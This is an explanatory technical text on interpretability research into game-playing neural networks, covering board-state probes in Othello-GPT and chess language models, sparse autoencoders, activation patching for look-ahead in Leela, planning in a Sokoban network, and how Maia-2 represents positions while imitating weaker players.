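AlphaZero receives the position as input, but a language model trained on game records receives only the moves and has to work out the position from them if it is going to use it. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed testing whether a model tracks the position by using prompts in a suitable notation, without examining the model's internals. For example, if each move is written as a starting square and a landing square, an experimenter can end the prompt after a starting square and check whether the model continues with a square that the piece there can reach.

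In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for a representation of the board inside such a network, using the game Othello. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can alter squares far from where it was played.

Their network, Othello-GPT, has eight layers with 512 activations after each. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and the input doesn't indicate which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible first moves and trained another copy without the games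 that begin with it. That copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

Li and colleagues then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, misclassifying at least 20% of squares, compared with about 27% for an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer neural network, got the error down to 1.7%, while the same kind of probe on an untrained network stayed above 25%. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

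Next, they tested whether the network uses this information. They changed its activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square, then let the calculation continue. If the edit works, the network should predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board, though the list of moves it received hasn't changed. On average, its predictions contained 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had had no effect. The edits also worked on boards that can't arise in a legal game, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. None of the network's training games led to such boards, so it could not have memorised the right answers.

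### From black and white to mine and yours

A change of labels made the board much easier to read. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"). Their best results for the same network were:

| Probe | Labels | Squares correct |
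|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Simple algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *m* be 1 for the mover's disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black if *m* × *t* is 1 and white if it is −1. Suppose the network stores *m* and *t* but not their product. A linear probe needs numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that make *am* + *bt* + *c* positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The expression's values in the two black cases sum to 2*c*, as do its values in the two white cases. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no such numbers exist. A nonlinear probe can compute the product from *m* and *t*.

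The new labels also made editing simpler. Li and colleagues had to adjust the activations repeatedly, but Nanda and colleagues could add one vector to each layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty"

The number α sets the strength of the push. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing a disc left 0.02. These labels also fit how the network works, since some of the components that gather information from earlier moves take it only from every other move, which separates the two players' moves.

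One of the controls is less convincing. Nanda and colleagues report that a probe on an untrained network got at most 37% of squares right, but Li and colleagues found that calling every square empty would get about 53%. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the results against a tougher baseline that uses only where discs have been placed. The linear probe for black and white scored below this baseline, so its accuracy was no evidence that the network tracked colours. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which strengthens the case that the network represents the board.

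Other researchers have found representations of the board in different networks and with different methods. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the game. They matched the models' features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without using labelled examples, and found that the models had learned similar features.

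### Chess learned from text

Random Othello games contain no strategy, but Nanda and colleagues had poor results with a network trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network was trained on too few games. He trained two language models on 16 million human chess games from Lichess, written as ordinary text and read one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against Stockfish's weakest setting, which he rates at about 1300.

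Each of Karvonen's probes classifies a square as empty or as one of the six kinds of piece in either colour, which makes 13 possibilities. He used separate probes for White's turns and Black's, which avoids the problem with *m* and *t* because *t* never changes within a set. The best probes got 99.6% of squares right, or about one wrong square in every four positions. Probes on an untrained network got about 75%, since so many squares are empty.

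To test whether the model used this board, Karvonen found a piece it was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations. He left the text unchanged, so a model unaffected by the edit would usually still move the missing piece. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on the board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The edits were imprecise, however. In one example, removing a pawn on c2 also made the model's other pawns less distinct in the probe's output.

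A model trained on human games can also predict moves better by estimating the players' skill, since weak players make different moves from strong ones. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model. Karvonen then subtracted the average activations for weak players' games from those for strong players' games, and added the difference to the model's activations as it played. Its win rate rose only from 69.6% to 72.3% from the normal starting position, but from 16.7% to 43.2% when each game began with 20 random moves. He suggests that the random moves had made the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicted weak moves. The 16.7% win rate was therefore an underestimate of how well it could play in those games.

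### Information a network may not use

AlphaZero's concepts have not had a test of this kind. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, and that a probe may have found something that merely accompanies the concept. Jonas and Kording's brightness test on the Atari processor had the same weakness. Editing a concept is also harder than editing a square. If a queen stands between its king and an enemy rook, for example, moving the queen off that line to remove the threat to it also puts the king in check. Changing the activations directly leaves the board as it is, but may put the network in a state that no real position produces, where its behaviour means little.

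The Othello edits are much better evidence that the network uses the board, but they don't show that it always depends on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the common account, in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game, the right moves sometimes appear in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happens more often as the game goes on. They suspect that the network uses a shortcut late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves and it may need only to track which squares are empty and something about their neighbours. Edits to the board still changed its predictions in these positions, leaving 0.11 errors per position instead of 1.99. The network may therefore have more than one way to reach a move, and may use the board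 to correct the shortcut's mistakes.

Researchers might also try to show that a network needs some information by removing the direction their probe found. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the network needs the information. The network may have the same information in another direction, which a newly fitted probe could find. If the network's moves stay the same after the removal, it may never have used the information, or it may have used the other copy.

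### Looking for concepts without naming them first

Each of these probes tests only for something a person thought to look for. Li and colleagues used the obvious labels for Othello, black and white, and when linear probes did poorly with them, they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Similarly, probing AlphaZero for more than 200 human concepts can't show how much of what the network represents falls outside those concepts.

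McGrath and colleagues made a first attempt to interpret each layer's activations by using an algorithm to break them into 36 recurring patterns without labels. They recognised some of the patterns, including one that seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to a square. Most patterns in the later layers remained unexplained.

A sparse autoencoder is a more recent method for the same problem. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, which in this case is another network's activations, **x**. It has to build them from a long list of directions:

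**x** ≈ f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + … + fₙ**d**ₙ + **b**

Each **d** is a fixed direction, which researchers call a feature, each *f* says how strongly that feature is active in the current position, and **b** is a constant. Training minimises:

loss = size of the error in **x** + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part rewards an accurate copy. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to describe each position with a few features. A larger λ makes it use fewer. Researchers hope that each feature will then stand for one thing, although the training does not specify what the features should be.

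Nobody has a list of the features an autoencoder should find in ordinary text, so it is difficult to tell whether it has found the right ones. For board games, at least a partial list exists. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess model and as many on Othello-GPT. One chess feature was active when the player to move had a knight on f3, and another detected a rook attacking a queen anywhere on the board. Many others only showed that particular characters were present in the text.

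They devised two scores. The first, coverage, takes each fact on a list, such as a white knight on f3, finds the feature that matches it best and averages the results over all the facts. Suppose a feature is active in 100 positions, 90 of which have the knight, and the knight is there in 120 positions altogether. The feature's precision is 90/100, or 0.9, and its recall is 90/120, or 0.75. The match is:

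F1 = 2 × 0.9 × 0.75 / (0.9 + 0.75) = 0.82

The other score, board reconstruction, measures how well the features together recover the whole position. It uses only features with a precision of at least 0.95, so this feature would not count. A feature that is active only for one common arrangement of several pieces can still contribute, because those pieces are on the board whenever it is active. Such a feature would score low on coverage, because for each of those pieces, it is inactive in most positions where the piece appears.

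*From States to Dynamics* (2026) used these scores to help choose settings for eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT, with an average of about 219 features active at a time. Its list of facts describes Othello discs as "mine" or "theirs", while Karvonen and colleagues describe them as black or white. An autoencoder with a perfect feature for "my disc on d3" would be a poor match for "black disc on d3", because the two agree only when Black is to move.

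Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions. A feature for a useful pattern that no player has described would not increase coverage, and a person looking through thousands of features might dismiss it as noise. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero without human labels and, with no list to check them against, tested them with four grandmasters.

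## Changing a network's internal state to test for look-ahead

Most concepts that researchers have looked for inside chess networks describe the current position. A program that looks ahead also needs information about positions that haven't arisen yet. In the knight puzzle from Jenner and colleagues, White gives up a knight on g6, then checkmates with a rook on h4. Leela's policy network finds the knight move in one pass through its 15 layers, but the move alone doesn't show whether the network used information about the rook move or only recognised a familiar kind of sacrifice.

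Jenner and colleagues say the network looks ahead if it represents its own future moves and those representations affect the move it chooses now. A probe can test the first part of this definition. To test the second part, they changed the network's activations partway through its calculation.

### Swapping activations between two positions

Activation patching replaces some of the activations from one input with those from another to see how the output changes. For the knight puzzle, the steps are:

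1. Run the network on the puzzle and note the probability of the knight move.
2. Change one detail of the board so that the knight move no longer works, run the network on this altered board and store its activations. In the example, the change is on h6, between h4 and Black's king, where any piece would block the rook's check.
3. Run the network on the original puzzle again, but stop after one layer and replace the 768 numbers for a single square, such as h4, with those from the altered board.
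4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the new probability of the knight move with the old one.

If replacing the activations on one square in one layer makes the probability fall sharply, those activations contained information about the original board that the network needed. Testing every square in every layer takes 960 replacements per puzzle. Patching can detect only information that differs between the two boards, so the choice of altered board determines what the test measures.

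Jenner and colleagues wanted changes to the board that matter only to a program that calculates further ahead. An extra black pawn attacking the square where White's queen is about to land would be unsuitable, because any program that detects captures would then reject the move. They generated a few hundred altered boards for a typical puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept those that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10% but hardly affected a much smaller network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters. Of these, they used the board that changed the small network's output least.

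Leela normally receives earlier positions from the game as well as the current one. Inventing a suitable history for each altered board would have been hard, so Jenner and colleagues first retrained the network to play equally well without any history.

### The square of a future move

Jenner and colleagues number the moves of both sides together, so the knight move is the first, Black's capture the second and the rook move the third. They measured the effect of each replacement on the log odds of the right move. For a probability *p*:

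log odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds by an average of 1.88. If the network had given the right move a probability of 50%, its log odds would fall from 0 to −1.88, and the new probability would be:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^1.88) = 0.13

The same reduction takes a probability of 90% only to 58%, so it doesn't always change the move the network would play.

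For comparison, they took the square with the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. Although this was the largest of 61 effects, it averaged only 0.55, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

In the knight puzzle, the square that matters most in the early layers is h6, where the two boards differ. In the middle layers it is h4, and in the last layers it is g6, because the network computes the knight move's final score partly from the activations on g6. The averages over all the puzzles follow the same order. This is consistent with the network detecting the obstacle on h6, computing its effect on the rook move and then lowering the knight move's score.

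When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the other moves, patching that square has little effect. This is surprising if the network's look-ahead includes the reply. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

### Cutting one connection

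Information about h4 has to reach g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. Attention heads move information between squares. For every pair of squares, each head computes a weight that sets how much information one square takes from the other. Each head therefore has 4,096 weights, and with 24 heads in each of its 15 layers, the network has about 1.5 million.

When Jenner and colleagues patched the heads one at a time, a head in the twelfth layer had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of the puzzles, its largest weight brought information from the third move's landing square to the first move's.

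They then used ablation, which means removing part of a network or setting it to zero to find out what depends on it. They zeroed only that one of the head's 4,096 weights. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, which would take a probability of 50% to below 18%. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, zeroing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. The network may have other ways of passing on the same information, or its choice of move may not depend on that information in those positions.

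Other heads have weights that follow the legal moves of one kind of piece. Out of 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could help work out what the rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information from its landing square to any square except the one it would come from. They allowed that exception so that the network could still take the move into account. The test used only puzzles in which the best line continues beyond the third move.

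The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other kinds of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. This result is hard to explain by a simple stored pattern. Such a pattern might include the fact that a rook can reach h4, but no rook is on h4 in the position the network receives, so what a rook would attack from there is a fact about a later position.

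### A probe for the third move

Patching shows that the activations on h4 matter, but not that they identify the rook move. Jenner and colleagues therefore built a probe that compares two squares, as an attention head does. It starts from the landing square of the network's own first move, g6 in the example, and gives every square *y* a score as the possible landing square of the third move:

score(*y*) = (U**h**_y) · (V**h**_g6) + c

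Each **h** is the list of 768 activations on a square. U and V are tables of learned weights that reduce each list to 32 numbers. The dot means multiplying the two shorter lists term by term and adding the results, and c is a constant. A second probe of the same form finds the square the piece comes from.

After layer 12, the probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy on puzzles it had not been fitted on, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. All these puzzles have one clearly best line, and the network solves them. An ordinary position with several good continuations may have no single third move to predict.

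### The choice of puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500. They discarded a puzzle if Little Demon 2 gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them a probability below 50%. They also required Little Demon 2 to give the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, so that the line would be nearly forced.

The results cover only puzzles that Leela solves. Leaving out the others makes sense, since a network that rates another move higher is less likely to represent the rest of the best line. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the three tests on puzzles that the network solves in its intermediate layers but gets wrong in its final output, and found similar but somewhat weaker effects.

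A puzzle that Little Demon 2 fails to solve doesn't necessarily require calculation. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters, so it could have learned many patterns that the smaller network couldn't store. The filter makes look-ahead more likely but doesn't rule out that Leela solves the puzzles by using these extra patterns, so the evidence for look-ahead has to come from the interventions.

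The filter also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a piece that the solver has offered. Jenner and colleagues analysed the other 17% separately and found generally weaker effects. In that group, zeroing the special weight in the twelfth layer did less damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. The finding about that weight therefore applies mainly to sacrifices, whereas the importance of the third move's square holds more widely.

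### Longer lines and other kinds of puzzle

Cruz's follow-up, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (May 2025), examined these differences in more detail in the same network. Cruz labelled puzzles by numbering the landing squares in order of appearance. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third on h4. If all three moves land on different squares, the label is 123.

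The head in the twelfth layer mattered mainly in puzzles of type 112, especially those that end in checkmate. Another head in the same layer had a larger effect in longer lines without checkmate. In puzzles of types 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect. Unlike a conventional search program, the network therefore doesn't seem to use one look-ahead procedure everywhere.

Cruz also patched the landing square of the fifth move, which is the solver's third. The effect depended on which pieces the players captured along the way:

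| Label | What happens | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that made the first move, then the piece that made the third | Strong |
| 11234 | The opponent captures after the first move only, and the later moves land on new squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The opponent captures after the first move, and the fifth move captures the piece that made the fourth | Very weak |

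The third move follows the same order, with the effect strongest in 112 puzzles, weaker in 123 and weakest in 122. This suggests the network reuses part of its calculation at different depths instead of learning each depth separately. However, some longer lines don't fit the rule.

Cruz reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves and starting with the move it is about to play. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, because patching its square had a small effect and, in the 1123456 puzzles, a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot show whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns. The reuse at different depths is evidence of some kind of calculation, but the dependence on particular capture sequences suggests that this calculation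 is much narrower than a general search.

### Do the lines compete?

A player who looks ahead along one line may not compare it with another. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing lines and did not test for it. Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela rated two first moves about equally, each followed by a clear reply and a clear third move. The puzzle could not end in checkmate, and the solver's moves in the two lines had to use four different squares. About 600 of some four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

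Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other line. This is good evidence that the network represents both lines. It is weaker evidence that the network compares them before the end of its calculation, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100%. If patching lowers one move's score, the other move's probability rises even if the network calculated the two lines separately.

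Later work on a newer Leela network suggests that it uses separate calculations for different moves. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's calculation into many features, much as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. They removed the features one at a time and listed the 100 that most influenced each of the two most likely moves. On average, 7% of the features on either list appeared on both, equivalent to about 13 shared features. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was below 2%.

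Some of this separation is built into the network, which computes each move's final score from that move's own two squares. Even so, the result makes alpha-beta search an unlikely model of the network's computation. Alpha-beta search uses the value of one line to decide how much of the next to examine, whereas the network seems to process the lines in parallel until it turns their scores into probabilities.

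### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small maze and onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is a route rather than a tree of moves and replies, and is easier to recognise inside a network.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in simulator to predict the results of its moves. Unlike Leela's policy network, which produces its output in one pass, this network runs its three layers three times before each step and retains its internal state between steps, so it has time to revise a plan.

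Bush and colleagues fitted two linear probes that read the 32 activations for each square. One predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could predict "never" instead of a direction. When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the arrows came to match its later moves more closely.

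To find out whether the network followed these routes, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same result. The network normally took the short one. They used a technique called steering, adding the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the short route and its direction for an arrow to the activations at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the network solved the level by the long route.

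In the third layer, steering worked in 98.8% of the tests on the player's own route and 80.6% of those on a box's route. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. In the first layer, the gap for boxes was smaller, with steering working in 56.2% of tests and random directions in 31.5%.

This test is more demanding than the one on Leela. Many kinds of damage could make a network stop choosing the right chess move, but few would make it take a specified detour and still finish the level. Bush and colleagues did help the network by marking the short route as unused again at every step, but they gave it only the start of the detour, and it had to find the rest.

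### How the Sokoban network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) found a simpler description of the plan in a separately trained network of the same design. Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, which are grids with one number for every square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and judged that 59 contained parts of a planned path. If a box has to move down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares the box leaves, and a "right" channel is active on the next two.

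They then erased the information these 59 channels had retained from the previous step, which cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To check that the difference did not come from the larger number of channels, they repeated the test on a random 37 of the 59, and this still cut the share by 41.3%.

Because the plan is easy to read, Taufeeque and colleagues could work out from the weights how the network builds a plan. Some weights start short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Others copy an active "right" value to the next square on the right, or turn the path when it can't continue straight. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. A wall produces a negative value, which spreads back along a path and erases its last few steps, so the network can switch to another route.

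When two routes from a box are equally good, the network's channels for the two directions suppress each other until only one route stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. After they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

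There is no comparable account of Leela. Jenner and colleagues can identify squares and connections that matter, but not the steps by which the network would calculate the rook move. The work on Sokoban shows that training by trial and error can produce a planning procedure, but it doesn't follow that Leela, which has a single pass and an opponent to consider, has learned a similar one.

### Interventions compared with probes and search records

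Cruz could read the opponent's future moves from Leela's activations with high accuracy, but patching the activations on the squares where those moves landed hardly affected the network's choice. A reader who saw only the probe results would probably have concluded that the opponent's moves were as important to that choice as the solver's own.

In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to make the network take a different next step, either by changing their channels or by using probes. For the player's movements, changing the channels worked 53.2% of the time, and using the probes 20.7%. They conclude that the probes had given weight to channels that merely accompany the plan. For boxes, the gap was much smaller (86.3% to 82.5%), so a probe can sometimes find nearly everything that matters.

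Unlike Deep Blue, a network that answers in one pass has no list of examined positions to print. Researchers can still use patching to test whether a particular piece of information affected the choice, and to make the network represent the board incorrectly.

Lin and colleagues changed a network's internal state in a position where White's queen could take a pawn on h7 with checkmate. A black knight on g7 blocked Black's rook on f7 from defending the pawn. They found a feature that marks the squares an enemy rook covers, and copied its activity from g7 to h7. The network's probability for the checkmating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, although the board had not changed. This is strong evidence that the network used the feature to judge whether the pawn had a defender, which a list of examined positions could not have shown.

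A small effect is harder to interpret, because the network may have the same information in several places. In the same position, White's bishop on d3 supports the queen's capture on h7. Lin and colleagues found three features, in three different layers, that carry this information to h7. When they cut all three off from the bishop's square, the probability of checkmate fell only to 23.4%. When they reversed the features instead, it fell to 0.7%. The second figure overstates how much the network normally relies on these features, because a reversed feature adds misleading information.

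The outcome also depends on what the experimenter chooses to change, as it did when Jonas and Kording disabled transistors in the Atari chip. Jenner and colleagues looked for information about each future move on that move's own squares, because the network computes the move's final score there. This worked for the solver's moves, but information about the opponent's replies may be spread over many squares, and an experiment that patches one square at a time could easily miss it.

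## Networks that represent a better move than they play

Patching measures how much a piece of information affects a network's final choice, but not which move the network favoured in earlier layers. In thousands of puzzles, the middle layers of Leela's network favour the winning move, but the network plays a different one.

### Reading a provisional move from each layer

Leela's network turns its activations into move probabilities only after the last layer. An experimenter can get a provisional answer from an earlier layer by skipping the remaining layers and feeding that layer's activations into the output calculation. This method is called the logit lens, after the raw scores, or logits, that a network converts into probabilities. A researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced it for language models in 2020.

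In Leela, each layer also rescales the activations it passes on. Sandmann and colleagues therefore zeroed everything the later layers would add but kept their rescaling, so that the activations would reach the output calculation in roughly the form it normally receives.

The network never computes these provisional answers in normal use, so the researchers tested whether they were meaningful by having the layers play a tournament against each other. A policy read directly from the input earned a rating of 351. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14, and the rating rose to 993 by layer 5 but only to 1117 by layer 11. It then climbed to 1356 at layer 12, 1670 at layer 13 and 2268 for the complete network. The provisional answers therefore show some chess skill, though most layers play like beginners.

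### A checkmate that disappears

In one of Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses. The lens gives these probabilities:

| Black's move | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 | 66.5% | 56.1% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes on h2 | 23.6% | 26.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
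| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The network plays the queen to c8, a quiet retreat that Stockfish evaluates as almost five pawns worse for Black. Two layers earlier, the checkmating move had a probability of 88%.

Sandmann and colleagues call such positions forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to favour puzzles that require looking ahead. They also required the network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Forgotten puzzles also occur in four other Leela networks.

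In 87.3% of the puzzles with forgotten solutions, the solver gives up material at some point, and more than three-quarters of the first moves are checks. The network plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of cases.

### Whether the middle layers had solved the puzzle

A middle layer could favour the right move for a poor reason. The early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the forgotten solutions begin with one. In the example, the queen capture already had a probability of 46% at layer 0, long before the network could have computed the checkmate. The right move also has 15 chances to rank first before the output, because the lens is applied to the input and to each of layers 0 to 13.

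The look-ahead experiments are a better test. In 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles suitable for patching, changing the square of the solver's next move reduced the score of the correct first move more than the same change did on 95% of random squares. A probe identified that next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The network usually contains information about the continuation, and this information still raises the score of the correct move, even though the network rejects it.

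It's harder to show that the middle layers needed this information. Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at layer 13. They then cut the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had found carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. The right move lost first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the other connections in the same attention head. Cutting a similar connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums because the information may take other routes. They are good evidence that look-ahead produced many of the provisional solutions, but some of the others may have been lucky captures.

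### The network's estimate of the result

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value output predicts a better chance of winning for the solver after the correct move than after the move the network plays.

These results don't contradict each other, because the researchers made each move on the board and ran the network again on the new position. In the original puzzle position, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, which is consistent with the poor choice of move. After the correct move, the average is 75.6%. In the checkmate example, the figures are 1.4% and 99.8%. The network gives the high figure once the queen has captured on f1, and evaluating that position is easier than finding the capture.

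Leela's search uses this difference, since it tries moves and evaluates the resulting positions. The engine plays the correct first move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to eight positions, in 92.0% with 128, and in 99.1% with 2,048. Someone who tested the complete engine at a normal time limit would hardly notice the problem.

The search results also show that the network's moves were wrong by the standard of its own training, which uses the search's visit counts as its target. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution.

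### Steering against safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers have a general preference for safe moves. They measured what each layer prefers with Stockfish's scores for features such as king safety and threats:

preference = Σ probability of each move × change in the score after that move

Suppose a layer assigns 80% probability to a move that makes the player's king safer by 10 points and 20% to a move that makes it less safe by 30. The layer's preference for king safety is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. Across ordinary positions, early and middle layers put more weight on attacking the opponent. Late layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

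This correlation doesn't show that caution causes the forgetting, so the researchers steered the network, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban. They chose the direction that, averaged over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, most increases the final preference for reducing the opponent's threats. At layer 13 they subtracted this direction, scaled to half the average size of the activations, to weaken that preference. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, this raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. It also recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. The best directions for safety worked clearly better than 50 random ones.

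The 71.7% is strong evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the override, but steering does more than recover forgotten solutions. In the set of 10,000, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These rates imply that about 240 of the 519 gains were puzzles that no layer had solved. A push towards risky moves will produce some correct answers by itself, because sacrifices are correct far more often in puzzles than in ordinary games.

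Another test separates the two effects better. Steering the network at layer 2 towards moves that expose the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. On these puzzles, the middle-layer lens readings stayed close to those of the unsteered network, and about three-quarters of the gain appeared in the final layer. The steering seems mostly to have weakened the late change of move, without producing a better solution earlier.

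Removing the final layer would be a bad fix, because that layer adds about 600 rating points, and layer 13 alone ranks the right move first in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the full network solves. Caution is usually sensible, since most sacrifices in ordinary positions lose material. Sandmann and colleagues found that 63.4% of forgotten solutions still rank first partway through the final layer, after the last exchange of information between squares. They don't yet know exactly how the rest of the calculation makes the network more cautious.

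### A network that imitates weaker players

A worse move is a failure for Leela, but it can be the right output for a Maia network, which predicts what a person of a given rating would play. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) asks whether Maia-2 represents less about the position when it imitates a weaker player, or uses the same information differently.

Maia-2 has 11 rating settings, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, which all use the same weights. The network first processes the board without using the rating. Two more blocks of layers then combine the results in a way that depends on the rating. At every setting, the same output layer turns the final 1,024 activations into scores for moves.

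The researchers collected 1,147,280 positions in which the lowest setting produces a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the probability of winning by more than ten percentage points, and higher settings produce the best move. They also wrote tests for 172 chess concepts. Most are about threats to a particular square, such as whether the opponent attacks the piece on e5 with more pieces than defend it. Others cover forks, pins and danger to the king.

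Linear probes identified these concepts with an average accuracy of about 96%, and accuracy for a typical concept varied by only 0.57 percentage points between rating settings. Probes fitted at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. This is strong evidence that Maia-2 still represents threats when it imitates a beginner.

The result is less surprising because all 172 concepts can be computed from the current board, which is the same at every rating setting. Much of this information may already be present before the rating has any effect. The concepts also exclude plans and long calculations, which could differ more between strong and weak players. Stable probes therefore show that the network keeps some basic facts about the position, which are a small part of chess knowledge.

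### Retraining only the output layer

To find out whether those facts could support better moves, Jiao and colleagues froze all of Maia-2 except the output layer, which has 8.2% of the model's parameters. They trained a separate copy of this layer for each of 71 concepts. The training examples included every rating setting, and the correct answer was always the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest setting.

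| Maia-2 on new positions, ratings below 1200 | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 14.4% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% |
| Features related to the concept amplified | 42.7% |
| Output layer retrained | 82.8% |
| Output layer retrained at the highest setting only | 80.0% |

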